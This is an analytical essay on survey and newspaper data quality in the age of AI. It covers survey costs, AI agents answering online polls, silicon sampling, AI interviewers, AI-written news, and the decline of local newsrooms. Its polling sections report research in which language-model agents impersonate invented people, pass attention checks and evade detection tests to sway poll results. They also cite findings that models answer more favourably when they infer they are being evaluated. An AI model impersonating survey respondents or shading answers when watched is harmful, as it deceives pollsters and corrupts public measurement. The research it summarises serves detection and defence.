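The BLS spends about $700 million a year on all its statistics, including prices and productivity, or a little over $4 for each employed person in the country. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly a fifth less than it spent around 2010. The agency lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025.

In 2024 the BLS planned to save money by dropping about 5,000 households from the monthly sample, and Congress provided about $6 million to keep them. This suggests a cost of about $100 for each of the 60,000 monthly contacts those households add up to over a year. Since only two-thirds of households respond, a completed interview costs nearer $150. At the same rate the full sample would cost about $72 million a year, not counting much of the fixed cost of design and analysis.

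Halving the margin of error for young workers in occupations exposed to AI would require surveying four times as many of them. If the BLS did this by enlarging the whole sample, it would cost well over $200 million more a year. Selecting extra households with young adults would be cheaper. Online questionnaires would be cheaper still, but they remove the interviewer, who is currently the best assurance that a person, not an AI assistant, is answering.

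## Opinion surveys when AI can answer the questions

Labour statistics show whether employers still need people, but not whether people feel they have any influence over their work or their government. Finding that out requires asking them. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has asked Americans since 1952 whether people like them have any say in what the government does. The share who said no rose from less than a third in 1952 to more than half in 1994. Britain's Skills and Employment Survey asks workers how much influence they have over what tasks they do and how they do them, and it recorded a marked loss of influence during the 1990s. An insurance claims officer who now confirms a model's recommendations would keep her old occupation code, but she would probably answer the question about influence at work differently.

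People can misjudge how much influence they have. A voter can despair of a government that does respond to voters, and a worker can feel in charge while following a model's suggestions. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* reports that 78.4 per cent of 1,000 US adults felt in May 2026 that they had little or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI. That figure alone cannot show whether people have lost influence or never had any. To tell the difference, pollsters need to ask comparable samples the same question year after year and know that people, rather than AI, are answering it.

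### Who answers a survey

The cheapest surveys use opt-in panels. A company advertises small payments for answering questions online, and anyone can sign up. The company then weights the answers, as official statisticians do. Nobody knows how likely a given adult is to end up in the sample, because that depends on who saw the advert and wanted the money.

Pew Research Center, a US polling institute, recruits its online panel by post instead. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), it writes to randomly chosen addresses from a Postal Service list and asks for the adult in each household with the next birthday. About 12 per cent respond to the recruitment survey, and 74 per cent of those invited to join the panel agree. Of those who agreed, 40 per cent were still active in June 2026, and 86 per cent of the members selected that month took part. Multiplying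 the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3 per cent.

That is far below the rate for official household surveys, even though theirs has fallen recently, and it could bias the results considerably. But nobody can volunteer for Pew's panel, and volunteers can badly distort a poll. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own panel, 3 per cent agreed.

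Relatively few careless or dishonest respondents can produce that gap. If the true figure is 3 per cent and a share f of the sample agrees with everything, the poll result will be 0.03(1 − f) + f. This reaches 20 per cent when f is about 0.175, or roughly one respondent in six. In another Pew test, 12 per cent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Telephone pollsters can reach a random sample by dialling random numbers, but few people pick up. Pew's response rate for telephone polls fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2018. Face-to-face interviewers get much higher response rates. The General Social Survey, a long-running US study that uses them, still got about 60 per cent in 2018. Face-to-face interviewing is also the only method in which somebody sees who is answering, which matters more now that software can hold a conversation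 by telephone. However, people tend to give an interviewer more respectable answers than they would type into a form.

### An AI respondent that passes the checks

Online pollsters have long used attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood tested whether these checks also stop AI. He used a program in which a language model answers as an invented person with a set age, education, income and party. He gave it 20 standard checks 300 times each, with a new invented person every time, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 trials. Each completed survey cost about $0.05 to produce, and surveys of that kind commonly pay respondents $1.50.

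Westwood also calculated how many false answers it would have taken to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have been enough, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

These numbers are small because the leads were small. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is a lead of 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the rival would put the rival ahead. The same 17 answers would barely change a poll that split 70 to 30.

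The study shows that a coherent answer no longer proves that a person gave it, but not that anyone has corrupted a poll this way. Westwood calculated the effect on the election polls without planting any answers. In most of the trials, the model's answers did not pass through a live survey page. A real attacker would also need accounts on a panel, and the panel would have to select those accounts for the poll. Westwood thinks that samples recruited by address or random dialling are probably immune. That seems right for attacks by outsiders, but a genuine panel member could still have an AI assistant answer the questionnaire.

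### How common AI answers are

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's paper treats several problems as one. They distinguish a person asking a chatbot for help with an answer, an AI agent completing a survey after someone gives it the link, and the harder case of an agent staying in a managed panel for months with a credible history and no human help. One of them works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, but Westwood published the code for the analyses and withheld only the part that submits answers. Their distinction is still useful because the evidence differs a good deal between the problems.

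Many survey respondents seem to get help from AI. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3 per cent said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with such a question, although this does not prove that they used AI. AI use on these questions matters for observing power because an open-ended answer is where a worker might describe something the questionnaire's designers had not thought of.

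Surveys with a public link have almost no protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a questionnaire that researchers expected about 60 people to complete. After three weeks they had 32 responses. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

For managed panels, the best measurements come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that worked best. Every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one of the five, as did 2.4 per cent of the people.

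They then ran the survey on seven online platforms. On Prolific, 6 per cent of respondents failed a test, which is not clearly different from the in-person group. The failure rate was 41 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which has since stopped accepting new customers, and between 8.6 and 19.6 per cent on the other platforms.

Some of those who failed were people. If the tests catch a share s of AI agents and wrongly flag 2.4 per cent of humans, then the true share of agents is:

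(share who failed − 0.024) / (s − 0.024)

If the tests catch every agent (s = 1), the formula gives about 4 per cent for Prolific and 40 per cent for Mechanical Turk. But the tests caught only 67 per cent of the runs in which a person helped one of the commercial agents. If all the agents on Mechanical Turk were that hard to catch, the true share would be 60 per cent. All these estimates could also be too high, because people at home may look up answers or paste text more than people sitting with a researcher. The samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform.

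A study funded by Prolific found much less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were worse than those of real chatbots, so they may have come from older scripted bots. Westwood declined to collaborate, citing Prolific's financial stake and outsiders' inability to test the tool. The objection is fair, but Zhang and colleagues, who all work at universities, also found Prolific the cleanest platform and Mechanical Turk by far the worst.

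Many suspicious survey answers have nothing to do with AI. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people abroad who trade panel accounts and get paid to fill in surveys in a language they barely know.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether suspect answers change a result by asking respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Without the flagged respondents, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. AI agents may therefore make the public look more tolerant of AI than it is. However, some of the flagged respondents may be people who use AI for surveys and approve of it, in which case removing them hides a real opinion.

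### What the panel companies can promise

Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists the company's defences. Verasight requires members to have a US mobile number from a paid carrier, compares their details with public records such as the voter file, and limits how many surveys each person may take. A year later, 8.6 per cent of Verasight's respondents failed at least one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, significantly more than in the in-person group.

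Verasight's limit on the number of surveys makes fraud unprofitable, and most fraud is probably about money. Zhang and colleagues also found some reassurance. Although the most successful agent passed four of the five tests in every run, and its designer did not try to evade the fifth, the designer knew the tests in advance and the agent cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. But someone who wants to change a poll doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, even the 97 false answers in Westwood's most demanding case would cost about $600. Getting 97 accounts into a well-managed panel would be harder than covering that cost.

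In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood argues that the technology to verify real participants already exists. He is more cautious in his paper, because an identity check at the start cannot guarantee who finishes the survey and may discourage people from answering sensitive questions.

The level of contamination that Zhang and colleagues found at Verasight would not overturn a lopsided result. When Verasight asked people how much say they had over AI, 78.4 per cent answered "little or no say". If 8.6 per cent of all answers were false, the true figure would be about 76 per cent if every false answer was "little or no say", and about 86 per cent if none was.

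### Replacing the respondents on purpose

Some companies now sell survey results produced without respondents. A language model receives a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and predicts how that person would answer. Researchers call this silicon sampling. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that models given suitable background information can reproduce the opinions of groups. The practice isn't deceptive if the seller explains where the answers came from.

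The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main US professional body for pollsters, set up a task force on AI. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), treats simulated respondents as the riskiest of the specific uses of AI it considers. They can help find broken questions in a draft survey, but using them to fill gaps in real data is riskier, and using them instead of people is riskiest. Simulated answers sometimes match the totals for single questions, but they often miss the variety of opinion within a group and the relationships between answers to different questions. They do worst with marginalized groups, culturally specific ideas and emotional subjects.

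In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's simulated survey answers with real ones from the American National Election Studies. The averages were close, but the simulated answers varied less than the real ones, and nearly half of the statistical relationships between traits and opinions differed significantly from those in the real data. The same prompt also produced different results three months later.

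Simulations are more accurate when they start from interviews. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The model then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey about 85 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This took roughly 2,000 hours of interviews with people.

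New opinions are difficult to simulate because a model has to infer them from older writing. In Pew's 2021 survey, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life. By June 2026, 56 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 49 per cent of Republicans. A model with data from only the earlier surveys would probably have predicted that Republicans were still the more worried party. Small groups are difficult to simulate because there is less writing by and about them. They are also the most expensive to interview, so Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues expect simulation to be least accurate where it would save the most money.

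Generating more simulated answers does not correct a simulation's bias. Westwood used simulated respondents to repeat an experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike on another country. When the country was not a democracy, 57 per cent of the simulated respondents were in favour, compared with 50 per cent of people in an earlier human study. When it was a democracy, 23 per cent of the simulated respondents and 41 per cent of people were in favour. A random sample of n people has a typical error of about √(0.25/n) on an evenly divided question, so a simulation that is 7 points off is about as accurate as a poll of 51 people, and one that is 18 points off is about as accurate as a poll of 8. Westwood designed the program to be plausible, not to match the population, so a purpose-built simulation might do better, but its users would still need real interviews to measure its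 error.

AI models may also be biased towards agreeable answers. According to *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, earlier research found that language models present themselves more favourably when they infer that someone is evaluating them, and that newer models did so more strongly. A model answering for a claims officer might report more job satisfaction than she would.

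A simulated survey is not a non-AI channel, even in the weak sense, because it has no original record to check. A claims officer who lost her authority last spring could tell an interviewer about it this autumn, but the model would keep giving the same answers as before.

### When AI asks the questions

An AI interviewer also conducted the interviews in Park's study. Using one changes an ordinary survey much less than simulating the respondents does, because people still supply the answers. An AI interviewer can ask the claims officer what she means when she says that the system "mostly decides", which a printed questionnaire cannot do, and it is available at any hour for very little money. In a randomized experiment with 1,200 people that Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues review, AI follow-up questions made open-ended answers more specific and detailed. In another study, with 399 participants,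 AI interviewers kept people engaged but did worse than human interviewers on sensitive questions and complicated circumstances.

The main drawback of AI interviewers is that they can make answers harder to compare. Pollsters try to ask everyone the same question in the same words, so that differences in the answers reflect differences between people. An AI interviewer that only reads a fixed text aloud poses little risk to comparability. The risk grows if it can paraphrase or translate, and is greatest if it can make up its own questions. There is usually no supervisor listening in, as there would be at a call centre.

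Human interviewers also influence people's answers, but each does so differently. If each interviewer's habits shift the answers by about 4 points in a random direction, the shifts largely cancel across 100 interviewers with equal workloads, leaving an error of about 4/√100, or 0.4 points. If a single AI interviewer with a shift of the same size talks to everyone, the full 4-point error remains, and repeating the survey with the same model will not reveal it.

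If a survey company keeps the full transcripts, including every question the AI asked, people can later recode the answers but not redo the conversations. A practical safeguard would be to randomly assign a few hundred respondents to human interviewers and compare their answers with those given to the AI.

### What an interview costs

Survey companies rarely publish their full costs, which depend heavily on interview length and on whom they have to find. The figures below are rough orders of magnitude for the United States. The face-to-face figure is for a long academic interview, and the others are for shorter ones.

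| Method | Approximate cost per completed interview |
|---|---|
| Answers simulated by a language model | less than $0.10 |
| Opt-in online panel | $2–10 |
| Online panel recruited by address | $25–75 |
| Telephone, random numbers | $50–150 |
| Face to face | $500–2,000 |

A thousand interviews might therefore cost $5,000 with an opt-in panel, $50,000 with a panel recruited by address and $1 million face to face. The estimate of about $150 for the Current Population Survey is low for a survey that sends interviewers to people's homes, because they do most of the later interviews by telephone. Pew pays each respondent $5 to $20, so payments alone for its June 2026 survey came to between $17,000 and $70,000. AI interviewers would not reduce these costs much, because finding people and persuading them to take part would cost the same.

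The difference in price makes it tempting to give up the expensive methods, especially with social science funding under pressure. But the price advantage of opt-in surveys may shrink. Zhang and colleagues expect that keeping AI agents out will make online data more expensive.

### Five surveys on the same subject

Roser compared five US surveys from 2026 that all used probability samples but worded their questions about AI differently. Pew found 52 per cent of adults more concerned than excited and 9 per cent more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 per cent expected the reverse. In the Ipsos survey, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent extremely good. Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found more negative views than positive ones.

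The 43-point gap in Pew's survey was far larger than its 1.8-point margin of error, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation even without the other surveys. Their agreement is more useful as evidence that the result did not come from one loaded question or one company's methods. However, the surveys agree only on the direction of opinion. In both Pew's and Gallup's surveys, 9 per cent gave a positive answer, far fewer than in Quinnipiac's, partly because many people choose a middle answer when they can. Comparing Pew's figure this year with Quinnipiac's next year could therefore lead someone to report a surge in enthusiasm when there was none.

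Following one question over time is a better way to measure change. In Pew's surveys, people concerned about AI outnumbered those excited about it by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. The wording differed slightly between those years, because the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples of what they do.

The five surveys share some possible sources of error. Quinnipiac telephoned random numbers, but the other four used online panels recruited mostly by post, so people who ignore such letters are missing from all four. SSRS, a research company, carried out Pew's June survey and, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, an Annenberg survey earlier in the year. A technical fault at SSRS could therefore affect both organisations. All five surveys also weight their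 results to match the adult population. Pew uses the American Community Survey and a supplement to the Current Population Survey, and the others probably rely on similar government data, so a serious error in official statistics could affect all of them.

Non-respondents are the biggest unknown, but they are unlikely to have reversed this result. Pew's respondents were 43 points more negative than positive. With a response rate of 3 per cent, the public would be evenly divided only if non-respondents were about 1 point more positive than negative, a difference of 44 points from respondents. That is hard to believe, but a difference of 3 or 4 points is quite plausible, and a gradual loss of influence might not move the answers by more than that from one year to the next.

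## American newspapers and the spread of AI-written articles

Journalism is the best channel for uncovering facts that somebody wants to hide, because a reporter can choose whom to ask, come back with a harder question and look for a document that contradicts the official account. Survey interviewers put the same questions to everyone and mostly have to accept the answers.

Suppose the insurer whose model decides disability claims tells its regulator that human officers make every decision. A household survey wouldn't test that statement, but an officer might show a reporter an internal memo requiring staff to write a justification whenever they overrule the model. The memo would be strong evidence about that insurer but almost none about the rest of the industry, which a survey would cover better.

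Newspapers can do this work only if they employ enough reporters and those reporters find things out for themselves. The United States has far fewer newspaper reporters than it had twenty years ago, and AI now writes some of what newspapers publish.

### How much AI text newspapers publish

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how many newspaper articles are written with AI. The researchers collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1 per cent of the articles, labelling 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others did not.

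Pangram flagged 1.7 per cent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. These rates pool all articles, so a few national papers that publish a great many make the contrast less clear. When Russell and colleagues counted each newspaper once, the average share of flagged articles was 8.5 per cent at 750 smaller papers and 5.0 per cent at 24 large ones, and the difference was not significant in a test that compares ranks instead of averages. At the median smaller paper, Pangram flagged only 2.9 per cent of articles, so heavy use is concentrated in a minority of small papers. One of them is a publication whose reporters appear to have been invented by AI.

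AI use also varied by subject. Pangram's average estimate of the likelihood that AI was involved was 27.7 per cent for weather reports, compared with 5.2 per cent for crime and justice and 4.3 per cent for war. This is mildly reassuring, since weather forecasts don't affect who holds power. But the estimate was 16.1 per cent for science and technology, the section where a paper would normally cover AI companies.

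Pangram flagged AI text in 31 per cent of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, against 8 per cent of those in English. Machine translation of human articles is probably not the main reason for the difference. When Russell and colleagues had a language model translate 300 English articles into twelve languages, Pangram usually became less likely to flag them.

In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged about 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* for AI use, compared with 0.7 per cent of their other articles. Politicians, executives and scientists who wrote as guests had the highest rates, while regular columnists had almost none. Some of the people with the most influence over public debate are therefore using AI to write their opinion pieces.

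Readers would rarely know that AI had been used. Russell and colleagues looked for any mention of AI in 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found it in seven. Their July 2026 abstract gives an earlier count of five in 100, so the rate fell from 5 to 3.5 per cent when the sample doubled.

### An AI check on whether people wrote the news

The researchers used AI to detect AI-written news because 186,507 articles were too many for people to check. They used the AI detector Pangram to identify machine-written text and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to sort the articles by topic. Two of the researchers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, founded Pangram Labs, which sells the detector and stands to gain if undisclosed AI text seems common.

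The most useful test of Pangram's false alarms uses articles from before ChatGPT existed, since people must have written nearly all of them. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, people would have written about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles in the main collection, or 1 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because detectors do worse on some kinds of writing, such as legal text, and formulaic local notices differ from well-edited opinion pieces in national papers. Even if the rate were ten times as high, false positives would account for only about a tenth of the flagged articles.

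Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed with 98.4 per cent of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4 per cent of its AI labels. At these rates, GPTZero would label roughly 8.6 per cent of the whole collection as AI (0.784 × 9.1 + 0.016 × 90.9), close to Pangram's 9.1 per cent, but some of the labelled articles would be different. The total is therefore fairly reliable, but a label on a single article is weak evidence against its writer. Both detectors may also miss the same AI text, particularly if somebody has edited it, so the real share could be higher.

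People checked only part of the work. Two researchers reclassified 100 articles by topic. On average they agreed with the language model on 77 per cent of them, and they agreed with each other on 87 per cent, so the breakdown by topic is rougher than the overall total. People also searched for disclosures and checked the facts in 200 articles. None of these checks established who or what had written an article.

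Human readers could check authorship. In an earlier experiment, Jenna Russell and two colleagues asked people who often use ChatGPT for writing to judge 300 articles, and a majority vote of five such people got only one wrong. If similar readers judged 1,000 randomly chosen newspaper articles, they could estimate a 9 per cent share to within about 1.8 percentage points. This would be a random-sample audit, in which people check randomly chosen records to put a limit on the error in a whole collection. Others could carry out the audit because the researchers published links to the articles.

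### Errors, quotations and reporters' notes

In the fact check, 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated contained at least one false or invented claim, compared with 5 of 100 that it had labelled human. AI may not be responsible for the whole gap. Papers that use a lot of AI may also have fewer editors, so their human-written articles might contain more errors than average too. Comparing flagged and unflagged articles from the same newspapers would help separate the two causes.

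An article about a county board meeting quoted several speakers, but most of the quotations do not appear in the meeting's transcript. Anyone could discover this because the transcript was public. Another article, about a newspaper's own history, said that the paper printed five days a week when it printed twice a week.

Many flagged articles still contained genuine reporting. Among those with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76 per cent had at least one that Pangram judged to be human. A reporter who interviews six people and then asks an AI tool to draft the story has produced six original records. If she keeps her recordings, an editor can check the draft against them, and the article could still come from a non-AI channel in the weak sense. But newspapers seldom publish notes and often promise sources confidentiality, so readers have to trust the editor to do the checking.

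AI-written text can also get into an article through the quotations. Pangram found long quotations that looked AI-generated in about 3 per cent of the human-written articles it could test. One of them, from a school official about a tree-planting grant, probably came from a statement that somebody had drafted with AI and sent to the reporter. Newsroom rules about writing would not prevent this. A reporter who met the official in person would at least know that the words were the official's own.

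Newspapers also repeat one another. Russell and colleagues found 16,580 identical or very similar articles in their collection, many from the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies thousands of outlets. A reader who sees the same story in four papers has only one observation, because all four will repeat any mistake the original reporter made. Rewording the story makes the copies look like independent confirmation. Pangram labelled 14.3 per cent of the reworded near-copies as AI-generated, compared with 3.1 per cent of exact copies.

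### Ten reporters who took up AI

To see how habits changed, Russell and colleagues examined earlier articles by ten reporters whose recent work Pangram had flagged. Nine had worked in journalism for about ten years or more. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before 2023, but an average of over 40 per cent of those from 2025. The low rate before 2023 suggests that Pangram was not simply reacting to their personal styles. None of the ten told readers about using AI, and none replied to the researchers.

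The rates varied widely among the ten reporters. In 2025, Pangram flagged more than 70 per cent of the work of four reporters and less than 12 per cent of the work of another four. One reporter, who covered national politics and civil rights, accounted for 519 of the 887 flagged articles. Excluding that reporter lowers the combined rate from 40 to 23 per cent.

The researchers chose these ten reporters because their articles had been flagged for AI use, so the sample cannot show how common AI use is among experienced reporters. In the full collection, only 1,453 of 34,608 writers, or 4 per cent, had any flagged articles. The ten cases do show that reporters with long careers can change their methods rapidly.

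Their newer articles also tended to be vaguer. One reporter's human-written account of plans for California's Salton Sea named the official who had spoken and the date of the meeting. A later article on the same lake, which Pangram flagged, described a "comprehensive initiative to reverse decades of ecological damage". A reader could check the first article by calling the official or looking up the meeting. If AI drafting generally removes such details, it makes journalism harder to check even when every sentence is true. But this comparison rests on a few selected excerpts, and nobody has measured the effect across the whole collection.

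### What newsroom bans leave uncovered

Some newsrooms forbid AI writing. In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists not to use generative AI to create publishable content. The *Michigan Daily*, the University of Michigan's student newspaper, prohibits it for text, images and sound, and its editors can dismiss staff who break the rule. Such bans seem to be rare. Of the 200 newspapers in the disclosure check, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI under certain conditions, two banned it and 186 had no public policy. Every paper in that sample had at least one flagged article, so papers with effective bans were unlikely to be in it, and bans may be more common among newspapers as a whole.

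The flagged articles at the two newspapers with bans do not prove that their staff broke the rules. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, one would expect about two of 200 flagged articles to be human-written. The flagged articles do show how hard a ban is to enforce, because an editor who suspects a reporter has only the reporter's word, a detector's estimate and whatever notes exist.

Rules for staff often fail to cover outside suppliers. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement with a list of recommended books, most of which did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for a syndication company, and nobody in the paper's newsroom had reviewed it. The same month the magazine *Wired*, which had a public rule against AI-generated text, published a feature by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. *Wired* later withdrew the piece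 because it appeared to be an AI fabrication. Editors had run the text through two detectors, which both classified it as probably human, but telephoning the couple in the story would have been a better test.

A ban on AI writing also leaves reporters free to use AI for research, which may matter more. A reporter could ask a chatbot which companies deserve attention and which parts of a 400-page filing to read, then write every word herself. Her article would share the chatbot's blind spots, but AI-text detectors would not flag it.

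Forbidding research tools altogether would make some reporting harder. Software can search a million leaked documents for a name in minutes, and a small newsroom may have no other way to get through them. As a compromise, newsrooms could use AI to find leads but require a person to read the original document, or speak to the person concerned, before publication. Reporters could also read a random sample of the documents the software rejected to check what it misses.

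Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep a log of how they used AI and that guest writers sign a statement about their own use. The log would help editors more than readers, unless the newspaper publishes it. Signed statements take little effort and would at least make undisclosed use a clear breach of trust.

Bans and logs don't affect a publisher's business interests. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI, so part of its income now comes from a company whose power its reporters are supposed to examine. They may still cover OpenAI as toughly as before. Many other publishers have signed similar contracts.

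### Fewer newspapers and fewer reporters

A ban on AI-written articles does not help places that have no newsroom. Northwestern University's Medill journalism school counts local news outlets each year, and its 2026 figures are the worst so far. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Local News Initiative, 2026) reports that 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026. About 5,400 remain, 40 per cent fewer than the nearly 9,000 of 2004. The number of counties with no local source of news rose by 26 to 238.

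Closures are accelerating less than the raw totals suggest. Medill's previous report counted 136 in a year, according to Poynter (2025), while the 170 closures took place over 13 or 14 months, or around 150 a year. That is a rise of roughly a tenth. The increase of 26 counties is more alarming, because the number rose by only about seven the year before. A single closure puts a county on the list if it has only one newspaper left.

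Newspaper jobs have fallen faster than the number of newspapers. There were 365,460 jobs in 2005 and 91,500 in 2024, a drop of 75 per cent, according to federal data in Medill's 2025 report, cited by the Courier-Herald. Medill has not published a later jobs figure, but the Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) describes a further decline. The federal totals include printers, delivery drivers and advertising staff. Pew's narrower count of newspaper newsroom staff fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020, a loss of 57 per cent.

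The surviving papers may have too few people to investigate anything. The *Southern Illinoisan* has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. A 130-mile stretch south of the state's main cities now has almost no local journalism. Two university teachers there have set up a reporting lab for students, and a $100,000 grant has helped start a regional news service. Across the country, about 75 local outlets opened in the past year, fewer than half the number that closed.

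AI does not seem to be the main reason for the closures. Newspaper revenue is falling by about 5 per cent this year as print advertising shrinks, the price of newsprint has risen by nearly 18 per cent, and some owners have retired without finding a buyer. But Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) also reports a 50 per cent drop in visits to local newspapers' websites. If AI answers account for some of that drop, they are reducing the income of the newsrooms whose reporting they draw on.

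An AI assistant cannot make up for a missing reporter. If nobody attends a county board's meetings, an assistant answering questions about the board has little to use except the board's own notices. Publishing full recordings of public meetings would preserve some of the evidence, but would not reveal what board members had agreed beforehand.

### Borrowing costs after a closure

The most careful estimate of what a community loses when its newspaper closes comes from the bond market. American cities, counties and school districts borrow by selling bonds, and investors demand a higher interest rate if they think the borrower is badly run or hard to monitor. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy, 2020) studied newspaper closures between 1996 and 2015. It compared the change in borrowing costs after each closure with the change over the same period in similar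 counties that had kept their papers.

The calculation is a difference in differences:

effect = (rate after − rate before, in counties with a closure) − (rate after − rate before, in comparison counties)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that raised or lowered rates everywhere, such as a decision by the Federal Reserve. Gao, Lee and Murphy found that borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points after a newspaper closed. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a county that would have paid 4 per cent would pay between 4.05 and 4.11 per cent instead. On a typical bond issue of $65 million over ten years, an extra 10 basis points costs $65,000 a year, roughly enough to pay one local reporter, or $650,000 over the ten years.

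Newspapers often close in places that are already in decline, and lenders charge such places more anyway, so the closures may not be what raises borrowing costs. Comparing neighbouring counties with similar economies reduces this problem. Gao, Lee and Murphy also used the arrival of Craigslist, a website with free classified advertisements that took income from newspapers. Craigslist opened in different places at different times, which gave some papers a reason to close that had little to do with the local government's finances. Craigslist may have reached growing cities first, but that would tend to hide a rise in borrowing costs, because growing cities are usually safer borrowers.

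The study also found signs of weaker oversight. After newspapers closed, government wages and deficits were higher, and officials more often sold bonds through a negotiated deal with a chosen bank instead of open bidding. This supports the idea that reporters had been restraining officials as well as informing investors. It is also evidence of a small shift in power, because officials and banks gained some freedom at the expense of taxpayers, who had lost a way to monitor them.

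A headline alongside Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) puts the extra borrowing costs from the shortage of local news at $1.1 billion a year. Rebuild Local News campaigns for public support for local journalism, so the figure is worth checking. An increase of 5 to 11 basis points would add up to $1.1 billion only if it applied to $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion of debt, a quarter to a half of all outstanding municipal bonds. That is conceivable if a shortage of reporters has the same effect as a newspaper closure. But Gao, Lee and Murphy measured closures, and many of the places that borrow most are big cities that still have newspapers.

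The study also doesn't show what happens when a newspaper stays open and lets AI write more of its articles. All the closures happened before language models could write a usable article. If a paper used AI to write its weather reports and used the time saved to send reporters to county board meetings, oversight might improve. If it dismissed those reporters and had AI rewrite the board's press releases, investors might eventually treat it much like a closed paper.

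### What one investigation was worth

In 1998 the *Washington Post* published a series on shootings by the city's police. Its reporters spent eight months studying internal police files, court records and FBI data, and showed that Washington's officers had killed more people per resident during the 1990s than police in any other large American city. Many officers had too little training with their weapons. The department retrained them, and fatal shootings fell.

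In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the Stanford economist James Hamilton used the series to estimate what investigative reporting is worth. He put the cost to the *Post* at $487,000 and the net benefit to society at more than $140 for each dollar spent, or about $68 million in total. Nearly all of that is the value of lives saved. US government agencies value each death that a new rule would prevent at around $9 million, so $68 million corresponds to between seven and eight deaths avoided.

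The calculation credits the series with the whole improvement, which probably overstates its effect. A new police chief had taken over months before publication and might have reformed training anyway. Murders in Washington were already falling, which gave officers fewer occasions to shoot. If police kill about 12 people in a typical year, the count will often vary by three or four (√12 ≈ 3.5) by chance. Unusually bad years also tend to attract reporters, and they tend to be followed by better ones.

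Hamilton also chose an investigation that succeeded. Reporters spend months on stories that turn out to be false, or that are true and change nothing, and somebody has to pay for those as well. Let c be the share of the improvement that the series caused and h the share of similar investigations that lead to an improvement of this size. If all of them cost about the same, the return on each dollar is roughly:

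return = 140 × c × h

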